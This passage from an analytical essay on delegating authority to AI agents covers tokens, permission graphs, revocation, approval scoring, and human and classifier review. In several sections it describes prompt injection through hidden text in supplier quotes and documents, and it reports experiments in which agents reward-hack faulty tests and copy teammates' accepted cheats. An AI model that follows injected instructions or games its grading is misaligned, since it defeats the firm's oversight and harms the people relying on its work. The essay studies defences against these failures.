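1. The first ordering agent asks to spend €17,000. The gateway reserves that amount, which leaves €3,000.
2. The second ordering agent asks to spend €17,000. The gateway refuses, because only €3,000 is left.

The gateway has to handle these requests one at a time, as it does with forbidden combinations. Dividing the money between the agents in advance would avoid this, but with €10,000 each, neither could buy the laptops.

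A shared total is harder to manage when the purchasing system doesn't answer, because the first order may or may not have gone through. Zhou and Zhang note that releasing the reserved money could permit an extra purchase, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. They suggest linking each pending request to its grant and its reserved allowance, and updating those records as services report what happened. This works better with services that can cancel a request or report whether it completed. If a service can't do either, somebody at the firm may have to phone the supplier.

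### Tokens that can only get narrower

The narrowing rule needs an enforcement mechanism when agents run on different machines or belong to different companies. OAuth's nested list of names records the chain of delegation but doesn't narrow authority. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow. An orchestrator with a macaroon for all supplier files could add the condition "only these three quotes" and pass the narrowed token to the reading agent, without contacting the system that issued the original. The token's signature covers every condition, so the reading agent can't remove one without invalidating the token.

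Checking a macaroon requires the same secret that created it so, as *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out, every service that can verify one could also forge one. This is tolerable inside one firm, but not if an outside laptop supplier has to check the token.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses public-key signatures instead, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. Its "invocation-bound capability tokens" grow by one signed block at each hand-over. For the laptop order, the token might contain the following:

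```
Block 0   signed for the office manager
          may: read-quotes, place-order    limit: EUR 20,000
          further hand-overs: 1            expires: 10:30

Block 1   signed by the orchestrator, for the ordering agent
          may: place-order                 limit: EUR 20,000
          purpose: "order the cheapest of the three quotes"

Block 2   signed by the ordering agent
          result: order placed             cost: EUR 17,000
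```

The service that receives the token checks all the blocks together. If Block 1 had added "send-email", raised the limit to €50,000 or extended the expiry time, the token would fail the check. Block 2 is optional and contains only the ordering agent's own account of the result. The orchestrator or an outside auditor can confirm that account by signing it.

AIP doesn't solve the problem of the two ordering agents. The limit in a token caps each order, but the service doesn't add up what the agent has already spent, so even a single ordering agent could use this token for two €17,000 orders before 10:30. Prakash leaves running totals to the software that runs the agents, so the firm still needs the gateway's record.

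In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds but missed hand-overs beyond the permitted depth and hand-overs with no stated purpose, almost entirely because they have no field for either. AIP's software checks only that the purpose field isn't empty, so an agent that writes "task" will pass.

The token adds little delay. In a test with two agents running on a Gemini model, creating, extending and checking it took 2.4 milliseconds of the 2.7-second total. A bigger obstacle is that many services don't check any token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, none of which had authentication.

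### Keeping permissions in a graph

The contents of a token don't change after somebody issues it. If the firm removes the manager's access to the quotes at 10:05, a reading agent with a token that lasts until 10:30 can go on reading them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, avoid this by keeping permissions in a central graph and consulting it at each request. The graph contains people, agents and files, joined by relations such as "may view" and "delegates to". An agent may open a file only if it meets two conditions:

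- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the file.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the file.

Once the manager loses access to the quotes, the chain no longer starts with someone who is allowed to open them, so the reading agent's next request fails. Nobody has to find the agent or change its permissions. Ibrahim and Li prove that their design never grants an agent access unless both conditions hold.

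The graph lets the firm combine different kinds of delegation. Scoped delegation limits what an agent may use, such as the three quotes, while conditional delegation limits the circumstances, as when an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. Each is weak without the other. An agent that has all the manager's permissions but only during office hours can still leak the customer database during those hours, and an agent with a narrow permission that never ends may still have it long after everyone has forgotten why it was granted. A condition also needs a reliable source of information, and it gives very little protection if the system relies on the agent to report which network it is on.

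In Ibrahim and Li's software development example, a planning agent asks one sub-agent to read a design document and another to change the code. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to the live system. The sub-agent reading the document may try to follow it, but it has no access to the code and the graph blocks its request. The instruction could still reach the other sub-agent inside a summary, as in the attack on CaMeL that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated.

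A graph is better than a token when permissions change often and all the agents can reach the same service, but a token is better across companies because the receiving service can check it without calling the firm that issued it. The graph adds a modest delay. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the agents in the graph, mainly because a few checks were very slow.

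Even with the graph, someone has to judge which permissions count as narrower than others, and Ibrahim and Li leave that to whoever designs the policy. For example, "may comment on any budget" and "may edit this one budget" each allow something that the other doesn't.

### A test with 516 scenarios

An agent with a properly narrowed scope can still misuse the authority it has. SentinelAgent, a system for US government agencies, therefore checks a delegated task at three points (Patil, 2026). Before a hand-over, the system checks whether the stated purpose contradicts the original request. While the agent works, the system compares each call with a list of permitted operations. Afterwards, it checks whether the output is of a permitted type.

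Patil illustrates this with an application for disability benefits. An intake agent asks a records agent to look up the applicant and passes on only the permission to read records. The records agent tries to send data outside the agency, and the check on calls blocks the attempt. The records agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile instead of the applicant's record, and the check on outputs blocks the profile.

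To test the system, Patil wrote DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios. Of these, 150 are attacks, including calls outside the agent's scope, reuse of expired tokens, and harmful requests worded innocently. The other 366 are legitimate requests from 13 areas of government work.

| Checks in use | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose only, with a standard model | 13.3% | 0% |
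| Permitted calls only | 86.7% | 0% |
| Output type only | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls and output type | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The purpose check adds nothing to the other two on this test, and it is the easiest to fool. In a separate trial with carefully reworded requests, it let through 20 of 23 attacks. Patil reports that a version with extra training stops 88.3% and lists that figure beside the others, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. The figure matches the result of a separate test on 190 government examples.

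The perfect scores deserve some caution, because Patil designed the system, wrote the attacks and drew up the lists of permitted calls and outputs. The simulated outputs also came with labels such as "demographic profile". A real agent's text has no such labels, so a person or model would have to classify it and would sometimes get it wrong. The test does support the narrower conclusion that a plain list of permitted calls provides most of the protection. But neither the list nor the output check would stop the €19,900 laptop order.

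### When a grant ends

The simplest way to take authority back is to let it expire. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to any system for revoking them, and suggests a few minutes for short-lived sub-agents. Expiry works even if nobody can reach the agent or remembers it exists. But if the manager cancels the laptop purchase at 10:02 and the token lasts until 10:30, the ordering agent can still place the order for another 28 minutes. A two-minute token would reduce that to at most two minutes, but an agent on a long task would have to renew it constantly.

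Revocation is faster if the agents are notified. SentinelAgent marks the withdrawn token and all its descendants as revoked, so cancelling the orchestrator's grant also cancels those of the reading and ordering agents. How soon this takes effect depends on the action's risk. For high-risk actions, such as payments and deletions, the system checks with a central service every time, so it blocks the next attempt. For medium-risk actions, it checks at fixed intervals. With an interval of 60 seconds, an agent that makes two calls a second could make up to 120 calls after the manager cancels the grant. For low-risk actions, the only check is a later audit.

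Placing an order belongs in the high-risk group. Neither expiry nor revocation reverses an order the agent has already placed, so the firm would still have to ask the supplier to cancel it.

### Agents with more than one source of authority

Revoking every descendant works well if each agent gets its authority from one place, but Surapani and colleagues note that in practice delegation can branch and merge. Suppose the finance department is auditing supplier prices, and its orchestrator has also asked the reading agent to read the same three quotes. If the manager cancels the laptop purchase and the firm revokes everything below the manager's orchestrator, the finance department's audit stops too.

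Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as at least one valid path of delegation still leads to it. Let *G* be the graph of all hand-overs, and let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that some path connects to a trusted starting point, such as the manager. If the firm withdraws one hand-over, *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

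The firm lists every agent with a valid path, removes the hand-over, and makes the list again. Agents missing from the second list lose their authority. The reading agent is on both lists because of the finance department, so it keeps working. The ordering agent had authority only from the manager's orchestrator, so it drops off the list if the firm withdraws the hand-over from the manager to that orchestrator.

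The rule also prevents agents from keeping authority they should lose. Suppose the reading agent has passed a quote in German to a translation agent at another company. A system that revokes only within the firm would leave the translator's authority in place. Under VERA's rule, the translator loses its authority when its last valid path disappears, whichever company runs it.

When several hand-overs are withdrawn at once, a system can miss agents that should lose their authority. Suppose the manager and the finance department both withdraw from the reading agent at 10:02. Neither withdrawal alone would remove the agent, because the other path would remain. A system that works out the two results separately from the original graph and then combines them will leave the agent active with no valid source of authority. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least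 one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals. A system can avoid the error by removing all the withdrawn hand-overs from the graph before working out which agents remain, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 workflows in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and examined 320 withdrawals in which an agent had another source of authority. In all 320, VERA kept the agent working, whereas revoking all descendants disabled it. This result follows directly from the two rules, so it mostly checks that the software works. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 workflows contained an agent with several sources, and 31 of 47 workflow graphs from other developers' software had a component of this kind. Shared agents therefore don't seem to be rare, although Liu and colleagues designed the 25 workflows themselves.

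A firm has to apply the rule separately to each permission. If the manager's orchestrator let the reading agent see the quotes and the finance department let it see only invoices, the agent should lose access to the quotes when the manager withdraws. The rule is also wrong for authority that needs everyone's agreement. If a €30,000 order needs the consent of both the manager and the finance director, either of them should be able to stop it. VERA determines who should lose authority but doesn't transmit the change, so a remote agent can keep acting until its own system receives the update.

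### Suspending authority after a security event

After an alarm, a firm often doesn't know yet whether anything is wrong, and may not want to cancel a grant permanently. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the authority that an agent has received, *D*, from the authority that it can use at time *t*, *E*(*t*). Their basic rule is

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

An alarm shrinks *E* and leaves *D* unchanged. Once the firm has dealt with the alarm, *E* can grow again, but never beyond *D*.

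Suppose again that an attacker controls the orchestrator while the ordering agent still has a valid token. OAuth's rules for token exchange don't let the purchasing system refuse the order for that reason. Under Agent-ZTA, a policy service checks the condition of every upstream agent relevant to the requested action. The service could refuse the order and still let the reading agent open the quotes. The policy can put the affected branch of work into a restricted mode, or into a "jail" mode that allows only a short list of harmless operations or none, while other branches continue as before.

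Alarms also affect agents further up the chain. Suppose the reading agent opens the quote with the hidden white text, and a scanner flags the file a minute later. Agent-ZTA can attach the warning to the orchestrator's laptop task without treating the orchestrator as compromised in its other tasks. It can also hold any order that depends on the comparison, which could stop the €19,900 one.

The design depends on alarms from another system. If the scanner wrongly flags one quote in 100 and the firm reads 300 a month, it will hold up about three purchases a month unnecessarily. Agent-ZTA also refuses a request if the information it needs about another agent is missing or out of date, so a broken monitor can stop the work as effectively as an attack. Khan and Syed work through cases by hand and give no measurements, so it is unclear how often a real firm would face either problem.

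### Turning "summarise this" into a scope

All of these mechanisms start from a scope that somebody has already written down. A request like "Order the cheapest of these three, for at most €20,000" is fairly easy to convert into a scope, but many requests are more like "summarise this", which contains hardly any of the information needed to write one.

Suppose the manager forwards a long email thread about a late delivery and asks an agent to "summarise this for the warehouse". The thread has two attachments and a link to the supply contract. Each part of the scope needs a decision:

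| Part of the scope | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|
| *R*, resources | Whether "this" includes the attachments and the linked contract |
| *A*, actions | Whether the agent should email the summary to the warehouse or return it to the manager |
| *D*, data classes | Whether the agent may use an attachment that lists customers' home addresses |
| *X*, combinations | Whether the agent may send anything outside the firm after reading those addresses |

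If the scope is too narrow, the summary may leave out the contract's penalty clause. If it is too broad, the home addresses may reach people who have no right to see them.

The right scope also depends on how the agent does the job. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can process records on the firm's own computers or send them to an outside service, which discloses the contents to another organisation. The manager might receive the same summary either way, and the request doesn't rule out using the outside service.

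Several of the systems in the survey try to derive the scope automatically. Some match the meaning of the request against a list of permissions. One of these, CAPMAS, puts the selected permissions into a macaroon so that later agents can't widen them. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. These methods save people a lot of work, but the matching may depend on a model, which can make mistakes. A token that can only get narrower doesn't correct a scope that was too broad at the start. If the model wrongly includes the customer database, every later agent may receive access to it with a valid signature.

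The firm can reduce this risk by letting the model see the request and the staff directory when it drafts the scope, but not the email thread, which could contain a hidden request for wider permissions. The model can look up the warehouse's address in the directory, but a new address given in the thread should have no effect on the scope. It also helps to limit which files the agent can reach before limiting its actions. Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to list everything an agent might do, and more realistic to restrict which resources it can reach.

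For the late delivery, a sensible starting scope would let the agent read the thread and its attachments and return a summary to the manager, with no permission to send anything. The manager can check the summary for home addresses and forward it in a few seconds. The agent still does the slow part of the job, while the manager controls sending, which can't be undone. If the agent finds that it needs the contract, it can ask for access.

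Some requests are harder to classify because their wording fits both a good purpose and a bad one. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", one of eight examples from Patil, could mean helping a charity or selling personal data to insurers. Patil's keyword filter flagged none of the eight, and a specially trained model rated six of them neutral. Patil argues, by analogy with a theorem about computer programs, that no fixed procedure can classify such requests without error, but concedes that the analogy isn't a formal proof. A careful human reader would do little better, because the wording doesn't show who asked or what they intend to do with the result. A better classifier can't supply those facts, so the agent has to get them from the requester, preferably before it opens any files.

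## Deciding which actions need approval, and who may give it

A scope limits what an agent can do, but a firm may still want somebody to review certain actions before they happen. Permission to perform an action is separate from permission to approve it. The ordering agent can place an order but can't approve one, while a finance director might approve a €30,000 order without having an account on the purchasing system.

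Firms have long used separation of duties, so that no single person can both request a payment and release it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the same for agents. They suggest fixed roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator (the agent that carries out the action), and they advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

Approval would hardly protect the firm if the ordering agent could approve its own orders. If the hidden line in the €19,900 quote has led the agent to treat that quote as the cheapest, it will approve the order for the same reason it placed the order.

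An agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, lists honest mistakes among the reasons agents take dangerous actions. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy, for example, has no reason to ask before deleting it, because deleting a test copy is harmless.

An agent can also get around an approval limit by accident. If the laptops cost €24,000, the agent might place two orders of €12,000 because the supplier's website allows only ten laptops per order. The policy gateway would block the second order because it keeps a running total for the task.

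In the laptop example, the office manager both gives the task and approves any order above €20,000. That approval protects the firm from the agent's mistakes but not from the manager's. A firm that worries about managers buying from relatives needs a second person to approve the order.

### Scoring an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend two levels of approval. Several agents must agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a human must also approve if the stakes are high. The guidance mentions system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as cases where mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't define where moderate stakes end and high stakes begin.

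Muruaga's gateway draws a line of this kind with an impact score. For an action *a*, the score is

*I*(*a*) = *w*<sub>1</sub> × irreversibility + *w*<sub>2</sub> × blast radius + *w*<sub>3</sub> × sensitivity

Irreversibility is how hard the action is to undo, blast radius is how much damage this one action could do, and sensitivity depends on the data involved. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights determine how much each counts towards the score. If the score is above a threshold, the action needs approval.

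Suppose the firm chooses weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.45. The laptop order then scores

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.49

| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sensitivity | Score | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the laptops | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Emailing a known supplier | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | No |

The email is harder to undo than the order, but it can do much less damage. The firm's original rule let the agent place any order up to €20,000 without asking. The score is stricter and would send the €17,000 order to the manager.

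Small changes to the threshold or the ratings can change these results. If the firm raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50, the laptop order goes through without approval. If it lowers the threshold to 0.40, somebody has to approve every routine email to a supplier. Two careful people could also easily disagree about a rating by enough to change the result. If a colleague rates the order's irreversibility at 0.6 because the supplier accepts cancellations for 14 days, the score falls to exactly 0.45, which isn't above the original threshold, so the order doesn't need approval.

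Adding the three parts together also lets a low rating offset a high one. Permanently deleting a designer's only copy of a month's work might rate 1.0 for irreversibility, 0.1 for blast radius and 0 for sensitivity. Its total score would be 0.43, so the agent could do it without asking. A firm can fix this with a rule that any action rated above 0.9 for irreversibility always needs approval.

A harder problem is that Muruaga sets the blast radius in advance for each kind of action. An email asking about delivery dates therefore gets the same rating as one accepting a €40,000 offer, unless the firm can treat them as different kinds of action.

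Muruaga suggests three ways to choose the weights and threshold. Experts can rank a set of actions by hand, and the firm then looks for weights that closely reproduce the ranking (a Kendall's τ of at least 0.8, where 1 means the two rankings are identical). With ten actions, the score could put at most four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. A firm with good incident records can estimate the weights from those instead. For the threshold, Muruaga's targets are a rate below 1% for actions that wrongly go ahead without approval, and an approval burden below 15%. Even this could be a lot of work. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and 15% need approval, the approver gets 30 requests a day.

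### Tying an approval to one action

Once the manager approves the order, the gateway must be able to check exactly what the manager approved. Muruaga's system issues an approval token that contains a hash of the request, as approvals in SecureClaw do, so the token doesn't work if the details change. It also works only once, in one session, and until it expires.

| Limit on the token | Misuse that it prevents |
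|---|---|
| One exact action and its details | The agent gets approval for the €17,000 order, then uses it for the €19,900 one |
| One session | The agent uses Monday's approval to buy the same laptops again on Tuesday |
| One use | The agent places the approved order twice in the same session |
| An expiry time | The agent places the order hours later, after the manager has bought laptops elsewhere |

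Muruaga tried each kind of misuse, and the system blocked all of them. Checking a token added about a hundredth of a millisecond.

Letting the manager approve requests in a chat channel can cause mistakes, though many firms would find it easier. If two requests are waiting and the manager types "approved", the message could refer to either, and the agent might use it for both. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, an approval given on Slack also has uncertain legal effect and carries less weight as evidence.

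A token shows that the manager approved this exact order, but not that the manager read the request properly. There is now some evidence about how often people do.

### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

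A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the 97 harmless ones. Measuring how well people review requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

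The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally does. They did know somebody was evaluating them, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

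People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This may be partly because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user can judge, whereas a single command may mean little without context.

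A request that reads "Approve order 4471, €19,900?" gives the manager almost nothing to check. A better request would show the original instruction to buy the cheapest laptops, the three totals and the cancellation deadline. The manager could then see within seconds that €19,900 isn't the lowest price. The totals should come from the price fields, not from the reading agent's summary.

None of these figures gives a safe number of requests per day, though the decline after 50 suggests that it's fairly low for this kind of work. Time also limits how many a person can judge. A developer who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 requests loses 50 minutes a day, and Anthropic reports that its requests can amount to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a firm asks for approval too often, users may turn the checks off, as many already do. In Anthropic's data, 62% had either used a mode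 that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission online forum, calls a related failure "agency laundering". The user formally approves an action, but the design of the request makes refusing so awkward that the agent has effectively decided. Valente proposes checking approval records for warning signs, such as large numbers of very fast approvals and approval rates that hardly differ between types of action. A firm could run the same check on its own managers. It could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally send a harmless fake request that any attentive manager should refuse.

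### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for individual and team plans. Given the same commands as 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

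These figures imply that adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0%, for the classifier alone, to 89.6% (943 of 1,053). A human approver therefore adds very little protection if they approve everything by habit. A person who receives a few serious requests a week might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

The classifier's design accounts for several of the problems with agents as approvers. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so it never receives an argument such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, so instructions hidden in a file or web page can't reach it directly.

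In the laptop case, this protection would keep the classifier from recognising the wrong order. The classifier would receive the manager's instruction to order the cheapest laptops and the agent's attempt to order some for €19,900, but not the three quotes, so it couldn't tell that this was the most expensive one. It might catch an attempt to email the customer list to a supplier, since the manager didn't ask for anything like that, but the firm would still need a program to compare the prices.

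The engineering post gives results for an earlier version of the classifier. A quick first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a separate test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate, because with so few cases each miss changes it by almost two percentage points.

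In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Human approvers can make the same mistake, but they may be the user themselves and, if not, can ask the user.

Delegation makes it harder to judge what the user has approved. A sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so a classifier that checked only the sub-agent would assume that everything in the task was authorised. Auto mode checks the task before the sub-agent receives it, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read, but this second check only adds a warning.

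If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic doesn't regard auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Agreement among agents

The scheme in the joint guidance relies on several agents agreeing, which assumes that each makes its own judgement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, although about 80% used GPT-5.6 Luna.

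The experiments measured reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

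When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid studied agents doing work, not agents voting on whether to approve it, but the numbers illustrate how badly agreement could fail. Suppose three agents have to approve an order, and each would wrongly approve a bad one 7% of the time on its own. If they judge independently, all three approve it with a probability of

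0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Now suppose the second and third agents can see earlier approvals, and each follows a wrong one 94% of the time. The probability becomes

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.062

or 6.2%, which is hardly better than asking one agent. This is another case of layers that share a failure, even though no attacker is involved and each agent would probably have passed a test on its own.

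In one experiment, rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those cheats in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. One likely reason is that the record showed them how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass.

The same experiment also supports separation of duties. The reviewer and the workers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which often copied cheats as a worker but rejected almost all of them as a reviewer. A separate approving agent can therefore help even if the firm has only one model. However, the cheats may have been easier to recognise than a subtle problem with an order, and the workers had a task to finish while the reviewer did not.

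Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before a cheat had been accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat was in the record without a label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. In another experiment, where nothing was marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An agent's objection to an order should therefore reach the other agents before any of them approves the order.

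If a firm wants agents to approve one another's actions, each agent should judge independently, using the original request and documents, and submit its answer before seeing any others. Agents shouldn't be able to read the list of past rejected requests, though people at the firm need it. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing rejected attempts to cheat from the record works, but doing so takes little effort.

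It may also help to start a new agent for each decision. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% and 32%).

The choice of model also matters a great deal. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so a firm shouldn't assume that one company's models are always safer. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. It is still unknown how often agents in an office would start or copy similar cheating.

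### What a supplier may rely on

An internal approval rule doesn't necessarily protect a firm from other people's claims. Suppose the gateway fails and the ordering agent buys laptops for €24,000 without the manager's approval. The supplier could not have known about the €20,000 limit and expects to be paid.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes apparent authority, a doctrine of agency law. A principal can be responsible for an agent's action if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority to take it, even if the principal and agent had agreed otherwise. It isn't yet clear how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents.

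Companies are already liable for some of what their software tells customers. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites a case from British Columbia in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable.

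Hacker and Holweg want EU contract law to recognise contracts that agents conclude, even if no person reviewed them. By default, these contracts would bind whoever deployed the agent. To make this safer, they propose an "authority traffic light", a set of standard grades that show how much authority an agent has. People would see a colour, and other software would receive the same information in a form it could verify. The deploying firm's internal limits on the agent would bind a supplier only if the supplier knew or should have known about them.

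In the laptop case, the order could carry a verifiable statement that the agent may spend at most €20,000. The supplier's software would check this limit and refuse a €24,000 order, or ask for the manager's approval. If the supplier accepted the order anyway, it couldn't hold the firm to the purchase.

The main objection to Hacker and Holweg's proposal is that it moves some of the risk from the company that chose to use an agent to the people who deal with it. Air Canada's chatbot could have displayed a coloured label showing that it had no authority to grant special conditions. Any discount it promised would then have been void, and a grieving customer who believed it would have lost the money. A company might also give all its agents the lowest grade, then honour only the deals it liked. The proposal therefore makes more sense between businesses whose software can check a certificate in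 milliseconds than for consumers.

### Acts that no agent may perform

Hacker and Holweg would go further and create a statutory list of acts that no agent may carry out, or may carry out only with stronger safeguards. It could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure, and making commitments above a fixed value, such as €1 million. They point out that German law already places similar limits on human representatives. For example, a person with general authority to act for a business can't sell the whole business. One of their reasons for the list is prompt injection, since a hidden instruction could otherwise commit a company to a ruinous transaction.

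A fixed monetary limit is easy to apply, but it's a poor measure of what a particular firm can afford. An airline might routinely spend €1 million on fuel, while a €300,000 contract could bankrupt a firm with ten employees. Hacker and Holweg allow for different amounts in different sectors, but firms within a sector vary just as much. An agent could also sign four contracts of €300,000 each and stay below the limit every time.

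The list's effectiveness would also depend on how carefully people review the decisions they take over. If a manager approves a €1.2 million contract as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the signature required by law adds very little protection. Automatic approval is less likely when decisions are rare and expensive, provided that the list stays short.

Valente proposes a much longer list, which could quickly bring this problem back. It includes public statements with serious consequences, irreversible medical decisions, and legal or contractual commitments, with no exceptions for the user's consent or the system's ability. Taken literally, the list would stop the ordering agent from buying 20 laptops, or even a box of pens, because every purchase is a contract. A manager who had to confirm each one would soon suffer from the confirmation fatigue that Valente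 warns about in the same text.

In the discussion below the article, Valente adds that creating another agent should also need a person's approval every time. The manager would then have to approve the reading agent and the ordering agent before either did any work.

The common law has an older and more flexible rule, under which an agent may pass on its authority only if the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the agent may still pass on purely ministerial acts, which require no judgement, without such permission. The rule doesn't apply to AI agents because they aren't legal agents, but the reasons for it may be stronger in their case, since they can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them.

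A firm could still use the distinction. Choosing a supplier requires judgement, so the manager might keep that decision. Once the manager has approved the supplier, quantity and price, sending the order requires almost no judgement, so the manager could safely leave it to an agent.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology prefer to address concerns about AI agents through computer science rather than through legal rules specific to agents. They argue that the technical systems around AI agents already constrain them, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. They also want agents to explain what they are about to do so that users can step in.

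This argument is persuasive when the aim is to prevent bad transactions, since a gateway can block a €1 million contract whether or not a statute forbids it. But if the gateway fails and the agent signs, the firm and the other party will still disagree about whether the contract is binding, and software can't settle that dispute.
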